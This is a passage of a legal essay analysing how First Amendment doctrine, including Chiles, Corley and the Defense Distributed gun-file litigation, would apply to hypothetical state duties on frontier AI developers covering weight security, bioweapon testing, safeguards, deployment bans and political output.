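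Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the majority had ignored the medical setting of the speech. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court had let Pennsylvania require doctors to give patients certain information before an abortion, because the rule affected the doctors' speech only as part of practising medicine. Jackson saw Colorado's ban the same way. Chiles could praise conversion therapy in public, recommend it to families and denounce the law, but she could not practise it on children. Jackson cited professional reports that the therapy does not work and can leave patients with lasting distress, including suicidal thoughts.

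### What *Chiles* changes for limits on model outputs

A state that defends a limit on a model's answers as product safety would be making much the same argument as Colorado. Before *Chiles*, it might have pointed to the statute's other rules, such as those on stolen weights and network intrusions, and described the limit on answers as a small part of a large safety programme. A court now has to examine the specific application being challenged, so if a developer challenges the statute only as it applies to written answers, the statute's many applications to conduct don't help the state.

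NetChoice, the trade group that was a party in *Moody*, declared that the "labeling game" was over and said Colorado's argument would sound familiar to anyone who follows litigation over online speech. NetChoice is right about labels, but Gorsuch called the question before the Court a narrow one. A limit on answers about weapons differs from Colorado's law in several ways, most of which favour the state.

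Colorado allowed one side of an argument and punished the other, but the pathogen rule takes no side. A model could argue for or against research on dangerous viruses and would have to refuse only requests for help making one. The rule therefore falls in the category Kagan set apart, and it is hard to see which idea a state would be trying to suppress by banning synthesis instructions. Kagan, Sotomayor and perhaps Jackson might therefore accept something less than strict scrutiny. But three votes aren't a majority, and Kagan and Sotomayor also joined an opinion that makes strict scrutiny the general rule for content-based laws.

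A legislature could easily lose this advantage, for example by letting chatbots recommend a vaccine but forbidding them to question it. That rule would have the same defect as Colorado's, however strong the medical consensus. Gorsuch noted that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and that under Colorado's theory a state could have punished counsellors who disagreed.

Another difference is that Chiles is a person expressing herself. Gorsuch called the spoken word "perhaps the quintessential form of protected speech". If a court accepts Salib's argument that a model's output is nobody's speech, *Chiles* is of little help to a developer, leaving only the users' interest in listening. But a court that assumes outputs are protected, as Warren did with burning a draft card, could not ignore *Chiles*.

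Her licence is the only difference that favours developers. It gave Colorado its best argument, because states have long regulated the medical professions, and Jackson relied on that history. Eight justices still refused to give a licensed professional less protection than anybody else, so a state would gain little from comparing a chatbot to an unlicensed doctor.

The state's best distinction is that Chiles's clients were doing nothing illegal, while making a biological weapon is a serious crime. Gorsuch looked for a "close causal connection" between the speech and separately unlawful conduct, and a state could argue that a model that coaches a poisoner creates that connection. But his examples are narrower than that phrase. A person who offers to sell contraband is taking part in the crime, while a developer whose model answers a stranger usually is not, and if causation alone were enough,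 a state could also ban chemistry textbooks.

The argument is much stronger for a duty limited to users whose prompts reveal a criminal purpose. Gorsuch's comments on malpractice also suggest that a court would more readily accept liability for an answer that caused an injury than a penalty for one that harmed nobody.

### How *Corley* separated function from expression

Governments have done better in cases about software, because a machine can run code without understanding it. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, such as Python, and other software translates it into object code, which is meant for machines.

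In the 1990s the federal government required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting it online as export. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared the code to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. The court considered what the code does only when choosing the level of scrutiny, which was intermediate. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

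*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) gives a fuller account of the difference between what code does and what it communicates. Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on film DVDs. Film studios sued him under a federal statute that prohibits trafficking in such tools. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, explains that the Second Circuit looked at who receives the communication:

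- A programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech.
- What a program communicates to its user may be protected, depending on whether it engages the user's mind or will.
- Code that one programmer shows to another can be speech, because the other programmer can understand it.

Corley had published his code for people to read, so the court treated it as speech. But the statute applied to the program because running it would decrypt a DVD, whether or not anyone could learn anything from reading the code. The court held that the statute was therefore aimed at the part of the program that was not speech, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

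A person still had to start the program, but the court did not think that a mouse click or similar brief action turned the program's function into expression. It contrasted code with a blueprint or a recipe, which produces nothing until someone understands it, decides to use it and acts on it. A laboratory protocol that a chatbot writes for a human reader is a recipe in this sense. *Corley* therefore helps a state regulate software but makes the pathogen rule harder to defend.

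A year earlier, the court had decided a case closer to the boundary, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000). A company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and it urged them to follow the signals mechanically. The court held that the signals were not protected speech, although they appeared as words on a screen. Because customers were not supposed to think about the signals, the court saw little difference between the signals and commands to a machine.

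### The litigation over gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered it to stop supplying the files to state residents. That November the state made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an overview in a University of Richmond law journal, describes years of procedural manoeuvring, much of it over whether a court in Texas or New Jersey should hear the case.

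On 12 February 2026 a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's suit. Krause rejected the company's argument that all computer code is speech and held that purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment. A state that regulates such code does not have to meet even O'Brien's test. She thought *Junger*'s musical comparison failed because a score has no purely functional use. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank can be an effective way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it.

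Courts in the Third Circuit now decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code by considering its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates. The party claiming protection has to supply these facts.

Krause also limited an argument that AI developers would like to use. The company relied on the Supreme Court's remark in *Sorrell* that creating and distributing information is speech, but she called the remark dictum, meaning it was not necessary to the decision. She compared the dispute to earlier cases about aeronautical charts. Courts have treated those charts as products, much like a compass, even though they are full of information. One of those courts contrasted a chart with a book about mushrooms, which it considered "pure thought and expression".

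The panel never decided whether these files were speech. The complaint listed file types without explaining what they contained or how people used them, and the company declined a chance to add the details. Commentators have nonetheless described the ruling as broader than it is. Everytown Law, which supported New Jersey in the case, overstates it in the title of *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). Edwards (2026), writing for a gun-rights site, reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the court denied protection to pure code because it is not expressive. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) more accurately notes that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided judges find the code expressive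 enough.

On 10 April the Third Circuit refused to rehear Defense Distributed's case, and on 10 August the company petitioned the Supreme Court (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The petition asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", or only when there are additional signs of expression (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey at first declined to respond, but Edwards reported on 25 September that the Court had ordered a response by 26 October. A single justice can request a response, so the order does not mean the Court will take the case.

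If the justices took the case and agreed with the company, New Jersey might still be able to restrict the gun files, because *Junger* and *Corley* both applied only intermediate scrutiny to code they had treated as speech. The ruling would matter more at the start of a lawsuit. New Jersey, or a state defending a frontier AI law, would have to satisfy the *O'Brien* test even if the challenger had not first shown that the code was expressive.

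The Third Circuit ruled before *Chiles* and refused rehearing ten days after *Chiles* was decided. The two decisions are compatible because Chiles's clients understood what she told them, while a 3D printer carries out instructions without understanding them. They would conflict only if a court called instructions functional because a person could follow them.

### Weights, agent actions and written answers

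Salib and colleagues rely on the software cases to argue that SB 1047 regulated weights for what they do. They point out that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. Their argument depends on the claims that weights express nothing and that the law was concerned with their function.

The state has good evidence that weights express nothing. Leading experts needed months and large computing resources even to begin interpreting the weights of a medium-sized model. In *Corley*, by contrast, the court believed that some programmers could read even object code. Most of the factors on Krause's list also favour the state, because a developer normally distributes weights so that a computer can run them.

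A developer could answer that researchers sometimes publish weights so that colleagues can examine them and test scientific claims. Krause's test allows that argument because the test depends on the particular use that the law burdens. Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain its files in that kind of detail. A company that lets customers use a model through a website and never shows anyone the weights can't make this argument.

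Whether a law is concerned with the function of model weights depends on the model's dangerous ability. The program in *Corley* only decrypted DVDs, while a general-purpose model does thousands of things, including explaining things to people. *Corley* is therefore a good precedent for blocking the release of a model that can break into networks by itself, but a poor one for blocking a model that can teach a user to make a nerve agent, because the function the state objects to in that case is communication.

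Paradis compares model weights with a compact disc. If a state banned a disc because of a song recorded on it, no court would accept that the state was concerned only with how the disc functions. A model's answers are not recorded in advance, but a state that banned a model because of its answers would still be acting on their content.

Salib and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they defend limits on outputs separately. Their argument about written answers depends on the absence of a human speaker, while their argument about weights depends mostly on what the weights do, so a court could accept one argument and reject the other.

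The functional argument is most convincing for the actions of AI agents. When an agent sends commands to a hospital's network, the recipient is a computer, and *Corley* would give those commands no protection. The language of the commands shouldn't matter, because instructions in ordinary English from one agent to another work much as code does if no person is meant to read them. An employee's approval shouldn't matter either. If she clicks a button and the agent then encrypts the hospital's files, her click is the kind of momentary action that the Second Circuit disregarded.

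The argument is least convincing for answers that a person reads. A chatbot's answer about mushrooms would look much like the text of the book in the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two readers used that book to decide which wild mushrooms were safe, ate the wrong ones and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, partly on the theory that the book was a defective product. The court refused to apply product liability law to the ideas in a book, even though the readers had relied on it completely.

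Krause's own reasoning also points towards protecting such answers. She discussed *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that passing on a recording of an illegally intercepted telephone call was pure speech, because its purpose was to give the recipient the text of the conversation. A user who asks a chatbot for a written explanation likewise wants to receive the text.

The state's best reply is that some answers are closer to aeronautical charts. Krause quoted the law professor Robert Post, who explains that charts lack protection because they invite their users to depend on them. A beginner who follows a chatbot's steps without understanding them is also dependent, much like the traders in *Vartuli*. Evidence that beginners succeed this way would support both the state's claim of danger and its claim that the answer is functional. But a person who has to judge whether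 an experiment has worked, and adapt the advice when it has not, is using his mind, so the analogy fails for the skilled users a state may have most reason to fear.

Some outputs fall between an answer and an action. A model might write malicious software that a user only has to run, or a genetic sequence in a format that a synthesis machine accepts. Defense Distributed's complaint similarly described some of its files as "ready for insertion" into manufacturing equipment and others as not. The Third Circuit did not decide whether that difference matters. It probably should under *Corley*, because a file that a machine can execute can cause harm without anyone understanding it.

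A legislature could therefore model a duty about outputs on New Jersey's gun law and limit it to files that a machine can use to produce a listed weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The Third Circuit rejected the company's argument that "may be used" was too vague, because the statute specified both the kind of file and what it had to be able to do. Krause noted that the statute does not cover a file about the pistol's history or about federal gun law. A duty drafted this way would have a good chance of meeting O'Brien's third condition, but it would not cover a protocol written in plain English, which a user could ask the model for instead.

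## Five safety duties taken through the whole test

Small differences in a frontier AI law's wording can change which test a judge applies. The five provisions below are hypothetical, though several of their figures come from real statutes. Each would apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

1. **Security.** A developer shall maintain reasonable measures to prevent unauthorised persons from copying or altering the weights of a frontier model, and shall review those measures every 12 months.
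2. **Testing.** Before deploying a frontier model, a developer shall measure whether people without advanced training complete the main steps in making a biological weapon at least 25 per cent more often with the model than with public sources alone. It shall keep the prompts, methods and results for five years.
3. **Safeguards.** A developer whose model exceeds that threshold shall install safeguards that block such help in at least 99 per cent of attempts in a standard test.
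4. **Deployment.** A developer shall not deploy a frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk of materially contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.
5. **Political output.** Every six months, a developer shall test its model for persuasive or misleading statements about candidates, ballot measures or public policy, and shall reduce them to below 2 per cent of answers on those subjects.

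Suppose the court assumes for the sake of argument, as Warren did in *O'Brien*, that the First Amendment protects somebody's interest in a model's answers. If Salib is right instead that nobody is speaking, the state has a stronger case for the safeguard duty and the deployment ban, and nearly the same case for the other duties.

### Securing the weights

A court would have little reason to doubt that the security duty exists to prevent the theft of dangerous model weights. Stolen weights can do harm whether or not anyone reads them, the rule's text doesn't mention any subject of speech, and a developer violates the rule by leaving a server unguarded. So if the First Amendment applies at all, the state meets O'Brien's third condition.

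Even Barthold, who opposes most regulation of AI outputs, accepts that a state may regulate a chatbot company's cybersecurity. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which the Ninth Circuit declined to treat as speech in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1999), though that ruling is not binding precedent. Paradis would disagree about the weights, but a developer has no free-speech interest in having them stolen.

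The word "unauthorised" leaves a developer free to publish its own weights. Without it, the sentence could prohibit publication, and the state would have to defend it in much the same way as the deployment ban. Extending the section to training methods could cause similar trouble. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms used in training, because engineers write, discuss and teach them. A duty to stop thieves from copying those algorithms would still be safe, but a duty to keep them secret would prevent researchers from publishing papers.

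### Testing for help with biological weapons

The state requires the test to prevent an epidemic, and a court would probably believe that. The harm would often come from somebody understanding a model's advice, the kind of harm that took Texas outside O'Brien's test in *Johnson*. But the testing duty doesn't stop anybody from receiving advice, and a developer that runs the test complies with the section even if the result is alarming.

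The text names biological weapons, which could make it content-based under *Reed*, but the topic only determines what a developer must measure. Evaluators have to read the model's answers, but no answer violates the duty. The *O'Brien* test is therefore the likely standard.

A developer's best objection comes from *Chiles*, in which the Supreme Court asked whether a law in fact "regulates speech in the case at hand". The developer would argue that the state is making the developer's staff write prompts and records. A court would probably treat that writing as incidental to taking a measurement, since the state does not dictate the words or publish them. The objection would be stronger if the section required an opinion on how dangerous the model is, because the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a similar duty in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. For that reason, the section requires only prompts,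 methods and results.

California's training-data law is a useful comparison because it requires publication, which is a greater burden than keeping a private file. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* describes the trial judge as holding that the law survives the *Central Hudson* test. That somewhat overstates his ruling, which was a provisional finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

The state still has to meet O'Brien's other conditions. Protecting public health is within any state's power. The interest is substantial, since, as Salib and colleagues note, the Court has accepted aims as modest as preserving access to broadcast television and preventing petty crime. The fourth condition limits the burden on expression, and a five-year storage requirement doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

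In the Active Site trial, beginners with chatbots did no better overall than beginners with the internet. That result would weaken a state's case for banning a model because it helps beginners, but a state that only wants to measure the danger can cite the trial's uncertain results as a reason to test newer models.

### Blocking help with biological weapons

The safeguard duty has the same purpose as the testing duty, but it prevents people from receiving answers. When the answer is advice, the harm depends on a reader understanding it. The threshold is based on completed tasks, so the state can cite *City of Austin*, which held that a rule isn't content-based merely because officials must read a billboard to apply it. But the section covers only biological weapons, so a court following *Reed* would probably call the section content-based.

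The developer also breaks this rule because of what its model writes. In *Humanitarian Law Project* and *Chiles*, the Court treated that kind of application as a regulation of speech, regardless of what else the statute covered. The state also could not easily call the burden incidental under *Chiles*, because the state objects to the answer's content, and an answer to a stranger who may be a student is not integrally related to a crime.

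Courts would therefore more likely than not apply strict scrutiny to written answers, though confidence in this conclusion is only moderate. A court might accept Salib's view that no protected speaker is involved. It might also adopt Kagan's suggestion in *Chiles* that strict scrutiny is unnecessary when a law doesn't favor a viewpoint. Quoting an earlier decision, she described the danger that justifies the strictest review as a "realistic possibility that official suppression of ideas is afoot", and blocking a recipe for anthrax hardly raises that possibility.

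Barthold's theory of editorial control supports the opposite conclusion. He counts refusing to help build illegal weapons among a developer's editorial choices. On that view, the state takes over an editorial decision even when it orders a refusal the company had already chosen. The state can answer that Texas lost in *Moody* because it wanted to rebalance opinion, which nobody wants here. That is a good answer about purpose, but the text of the duty still singles out a subject.

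A developer anxious to reach 99 per cent would also set its filter to refuse related questions, such as how a vaccine is made or why a laboratory leaked. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made a bookseller liable for an obscene book even if he did not know what was in it. A bookseller facing that risk would stock only what he had inspected, and his customers would lose access to lawful books. Barthold applies the case to AI, and it fits this duty well.

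Some outputs can help with weapons without anyone reading them. A model might operate laboratory equipment itself or write a file that a synthesis machine can run. *Corley* upheld limits on a decryption program because of what the program did, which supports applying O'Brien's test to those outputs. One sentence in a statute can therefore need two different tests, depending on the output.

### Withholding a dangerous model

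The deployment ban mentions no topic and no information, so it is neutral on its face. Its purpose is public safety. The results of the other steps depend on why a particular model is dangerous.

If a model can break into a power grid's controls by itself, the damage does not depend on anyone's understanding, and words don't trigger the ban in any important sense, so O'Brien's test applies. Applied here, the ban resembles the ban on outdoor fires that Gorsuch mentioned in *Chiles*.

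Now suppose that a model can only answer questions, and the state objects because its answers would teach novices to make a pathogen. The statute is the same, but the risk is unreasonable because of the content of the answers. A court following *Chiles* would examine that application separately and would probably apply strict scrutiny. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, for the same reasons as with the safeguard duty.

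O'Brien's fourth condition could defeat the ban even for the model that attacks power grids, because users would also lose all of its harmless answers. Massachusetts lost *McCullen* on similar grounds, after the Court had accepted that its law was content-neutral. Salib and colleagues note that SB 1047, as it stood in mid-2024, would have let a developer either certify that it had reasonably excluded certain hazardous capabilities or install precautions against their misuse. That option would help, because a ban that allows release with adequate precautions restricts much less than one that does not.

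They also concede that a state would fail the intermediate test if it purposely set a safety standard that nobody could meet. An "unreasonable risk" standard avoids that problem, but an "any risk" standard would probably be impossible to meet, because no one can show that a general-purpose model is harmless no matter who uses it.

### Reducing persuasive political output

The political-output duty works by changing what voters read and how far they are persuaded, even if the state says the purpose is to protect elections. *Moody* held that a state's wish to improve the mix of private speech is related to the suppression of expression. The duty's text also names political subjects, and a developer breaks the rule through its model's words. An official must decide which statements about public policy are misleading, which could easily become a judgement about viewpoint. Strict scrutiny therefore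 applies, and the state would almost certainly lose.

The First Amendment also protects persuasion, so the state cannot call a persuasive answer a defect, as it might a leaked password. It cannot rely on falsity alone either, because under *Alvarez* some false statements are protected.

On its own, the testing half of the duty would operate exactly as the biological testing duty does. A developer would measure something, write down the result and remain free to release the model. But the state's interest would be different, because this test looks for influence on voters rather than a capability that could kill people. A test-only version would therefore fail O'Brien's third condition, although it silenced nobody directly. A court might still uphold it if it found the burden slight, but most judges would be uneasy about a government file on which chatbots are politically persuasive.

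The political-output duty targets content that AI systems create, so it lacks a defence that Colorado's repealed law on algorithmic discrimination had. Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that the National Association of Attorneys General described the Colorado law as affecting predictive systems that make decisions, not generative systems such as ChatGPT that create content.

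A legislature worried about chatbots and elections has narrower options. The Supreme Court remarked in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A state can also choose what it buys. Barthold thinks that a 2025 executive order against "woke AI" may be constitutional because it concerns models the federal government uses, but that it would plainly be invalid if it covered every model.

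### What strict scrutiny would cost the state

A state that fails O'Brien's third condition can still win if its law survives strict scrutiny, but almost no government has managed this. In the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, Justice Thomas defined strict scrutiny as requiring the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. He wrote that the Court had only once held that a law triggered strict scrutiny in a First Amendment case and satisfied it. The Volokh Conspiracy published the passage on the day of the decision, in a post by a First Amendment lawyer who expected to cite it often against content-based laws.

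Thomas's count leaves out two laws that survived strict scrutiny, one on campaigning near polling places (*Burson v. Freeman*, 1992) and one on judicial candidates asking for donations (*Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*, 2015). In each case, though, only four of the five justices who upheld the law agreed that strict scrutiny was the right test.

Thomas had in mind the terrorism statute in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which also concerned expert help to dangerous people. He nevertheless called the Supreme Court's decision an "unusual application" of strict scrutiny. The statute applied only to speakers who knew they were dealing with terrorist groups, whereas a developer answering the public has no comparable knowledge of its users. A state legislature also could not expect the deference that Congress and the executive branch received on a matter of foreign affairs.

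Cole (2013) notes that the government argued only that its law deserved intermediate scrutiny. All nine justices rejected that argument, but six still upheld the law, even though the government had not claimed it could pass a stricter test. No state should count on the same outcome, so its lawyers should defend the safeguard duty under both tests from the start, with evidence for each.

#### The safeguard duty

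Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, but a state would have difficulty proving that this rule is necessary. In *Brown*, the case about violent video games, the Court required California to identify an actual problem and said that ambiguous proof was not enough. A state would lose if it relied only on the Active Site results. It would need evidence about current models, or about users with enough training to benefit from the advice.

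A developer would then suggest less restrictive measures. The state could punish people who misuse the advice, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would restrict no speech. The state could reply that punishment comes too late and that a determined poisoner might order from abroad or use a natural toxin. These replies are reasonable because a state does not have to choose an alternative that works less well. But the state has to prove these claims, and a court would notice if the legislature had never tried screening.

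As drafted, the safeguard duty would probably fail. It makes no allowance for scientists, and the 99 per cent figure encourages developers to refuse lawful questions. A version that covered only detailed help that is not already public, and gave verified researchers access, would have perhaps an even chance of passing.

#### The deployment ban

When the danger is the model's advice, the ban is harder to defend than the safeguards, because it withholds every answer to stop a few. The statute also contains a less restrictive alternative, releasing the model with safeguards, so the state would have to prove that safeguards don't work well enough.

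It might be able to. Salib and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that there was no reliable way to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards. But such evidence weakens the safeguard duty, since a filter that people can easily defeat does little to prevent an epidemic. A state defending both provisions would need a more careful argument, such as that filters are adequate for moderately capable models but not for the most dangerous ones.

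The argument for withholding is strongest when a developer plans to publish the weights. Users can then run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, so the less restrictive alternative is largely unavailable. Salib and colleagues accepted that SB 1047 would have restricted some open releases for this reason. The state would still have to show that the particular model was dangerous, and a general fear of open models would not be enough.

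Strict scrutiny's drawbacks therefore include a risk to safety. O'Brien's test lets a state act on reasonable predictions and require a margin of error, while strict scrutiny makes it wait for better evidence and accept a narrower rule. Some dangerous models may be released in the meantime.

### The results

| Duty | Purpose a court would credit | How the harm arises | Text | Do words trigger it? | Likely test and result | Confidence |
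|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure weights | Preventing theft | Without a reader | Neutral | No | O'Brien at most; upheld | High |
| 2. Test and keep records | Preventing epidemics | Often through advice, which the duty does not block | Names a subject to measure | No | O'Brien; upheld | Fairly high |
| 3. Install safeguards | Preventing epidemics | Through advice, or through a machine's actions | Probably content-based | Yes, for written answers | Strict scrutiny for advice, and probably struck down as drafted; O'Brien for machine-run outputs | Moderate |
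| 4. Withhold a dangerous model | Preventing mass death and damage | Depends on the model | Neutral | Only if its answers are the danger | O'Brien for autonomous attacks, and upheld if safeguards can permit release; strict scrutiny for advice, and probably struck down | Fairly high for attacks; moderate for advice |
| 5. Reduce political persuasion | Changing political debate | Through persuasion | Content-based, perhaps viewpoint-based | Yes | Strict scrutiny; struck down | High |

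### Changing one fact

#### An ideological finding

Suppose the legislature adds a finding to the preamble that frontier models "undermine public confidence in vaccines and health authorities" but leaves the operative text unchanged.

For the testing duty, a court could ask, as in *TikTok*, whether the legislature would have passed the same provision for the neutral reason alone. The legislature probably would have if the record contained evidence about biological weapons, because testing for weapons assistance would do little to identify vaccine sceptics. A court would still probably apply the *O'Brien* test, but confidence in that prediction drops from fairly high to moderate.

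The finding does more damage to the safeguard duty. The state hoped to avoid strict scrutiny partly by relying on Kagan's point about laws that suppress no idea, and the legislature has now named an idea it dislikes. The finding weakens the deployment ban most, because "unreasonable risk" is open-ended. An attorney general could claim that a model sceptical of vaccines might contribute to more than 50 deaths, and the preamble would support that reading. Even the developer of a model that attacks power grids would quote the finding, though the state should still win when the law is applied to that model.

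In its suit against Colorado, xAI (2026) accused the state of trying to embed its "preferred views" in AI systems, though the company had no enacted finding to quote. A preamble like this one would give a developer much better evidence.

#### A topic list instead of a threshold

The drafters might instead find the 25 per cent threshold too hard to measure and replace it with four subjects: virology, toxicology, aerosol science and gene synthesis. The testing duty would then be more burdensome and less useful, because a developer would have to record harmless answers to school questions. The duty still wouldn't block any answers, so O'Brien's test would probably apply, but the case for the duty would be weaker on the fourth condition.

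The safeguard duty would instead require a developer to block answers about whole sciences, including the answer to a nurse's question about how influenza spreads. The state could no longer rely on *City of Austin*, because the text would sort answers only by topic. The duty would also fail strict scrutiny.

If the same list defined which models a developer may not deploy, the ban would lose its neutral wording. It would also no longer cover a model that attacks power grids but knows no virology. That is the ban's easiest application to defend, and the hardest one would still be covered.

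#### An exemption for favoured speakers

Suppose the legislature exempts models built by public universities and accredited news organisations. A court applies strict scrutiny to a preference among speakers when it reflects a preference about content. The state might be able to explain the exemption for universities if their models are available only to staff working in supervised laboratories. It would struggle to explain the exemption for news organisations, because their models could teach a reader to make a toxin as well as any other developer's models could.

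With the exemption, the testing duty might survive because it puts only a small burden on the companies still covered, but a court would look harder at the state's purpose. The safeguard duty would probably fail, because a state that says it must block every such answer to prevent an epidemic can't easily explain why it lets a newspaper's chatbot give them. The deployment ban would have the same weakness wherever the danger comes from the model's advice.

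An exemption based on viewpoint would be even worse. In her *Chiles* opinion, Kagan notes that *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) forbids viewpoint discrimination even within categories of unprotected speech, such as fighting words. So a state could persuade a court that instructions for a weapon are unprotected and still lose because it exempted developers whose politics it liked.

But developers might gain little from winning on this ground, because a court could remove the exemption and leave the duty in force, as in *Barr*.

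### Drafting choices

Most of the state's risk comes from the safeguard duty, and a legislature could reduce that risk by dividing the duty into three subsections. The first could cover files that a machine can use to make a listed agent, which should qualify for O'Brien's test. The second could cover help for users whose prompts show that they intend to commit a crime, or whom the developer knows to belong to a terrorist group. Of the three, this is the closest to unprotected speech. The third could require developers to verify other users before giving detailed help above the threshold. Only this subsection would depend on winning the hardest argument, and a severability clause would keep the other two in force if a court struck it down.

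Wherever words trigger a duty, knowledge should be an element of the violation. A knowledge element answers the objection from *Smith*, because a developer that did not know its filter had failed would not be liable until somebody told it. It also makes the duty more like the terrorism statute in *Humanitarian Law Project*. But a careless developer may then prefer not to know, so there is good reason to keep the testing duty as a separate requirement.

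The blocking requirement needs a limit as well. A drafter could excuse a developer from reaching 99 per cent if doing so would make the model refuse a substantial share of ordinary scientific questions. That seems better than ordering the developer to make the model answer those questions, which would involve the state in the kind of editorial choices at issue in *Moody*.

To enforce the deployment ban, the attorney general should have to state in writing which capability makes a model's risk unreasonable. A court could then see whether the case concerns the model's ability to carry out an autonomous attack or the answers it gives. Without such a statement, a developer could describe every enforcement action as punishment for speech, and the state would have to explain its reasons after the fact.

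The limits also have to be in the statute. In *Chiles*, Colorado first offered a narrower reading of its law in the Supreme Court, and the justices rejected it because it would have made much of the text superfluous. They noted that the state had fought the case through three courts and still would not promise not to act against Chiles. She had sued before the state took any action against her, and a developer facing a credible threat of a penalty could do the same.

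A legislature that finds all this too risky could drop the safeguard penalty and instead make developers liable for injuries their models cause. Gorsuch's comments on malpractice in *Chiles* suggest that such a rule would leave more room for protected speech. Nobody could sue over a catastrophe until it had happened, but the threat of liability might still make developers more careful beforehand.

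### Errors on both sides

States tend to defend the whole statute with the facts that suit the provision that is easiest to defend. The security duty is a conduct rule, so their lawyers describe the safeguard duty as one too. *Chiles* rejected that way of arguing. Calling a chatbot a product doesn't help much either. Barthold points out that books and films are products, and that a dangerous message doesn't make them defective. The state would do better to concede that some applications of the statute restrict speech and to focus on proving the danger.

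Developers make the opposite mistake and treat every duty as if it were the safeguard duty. Barthold writes that when a product is speech, a "duty of care" amounts to a duty to censor. That is a fair criticism of a rule that penalises answers, but it does not apply to a duty to guard a server or run a test, as his own concession about cybersecurity shows.

The slogan "code is speech" causes similar confusion. Mark and Scher read *Bernstein* as protecting an encryption program because its author used it to communicate with other researchers, not because all software is speech. A company that keeps its model's weights on a private server communicates nothing with them. It may have a good claim on behalf of its users, who want to read the model's answers, but it would have to make that claim about a particular rule that blocks those answers.

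Developers who share NetChoice's enthusiasm for *Chiles* still have to persuade a court to extend the decision to a viewpoint-neutral safeguard. A record of the lawful questions its model had to refuse would help a developer, because those refusals are the injury a judge would weigh against the risk of an epidemic.
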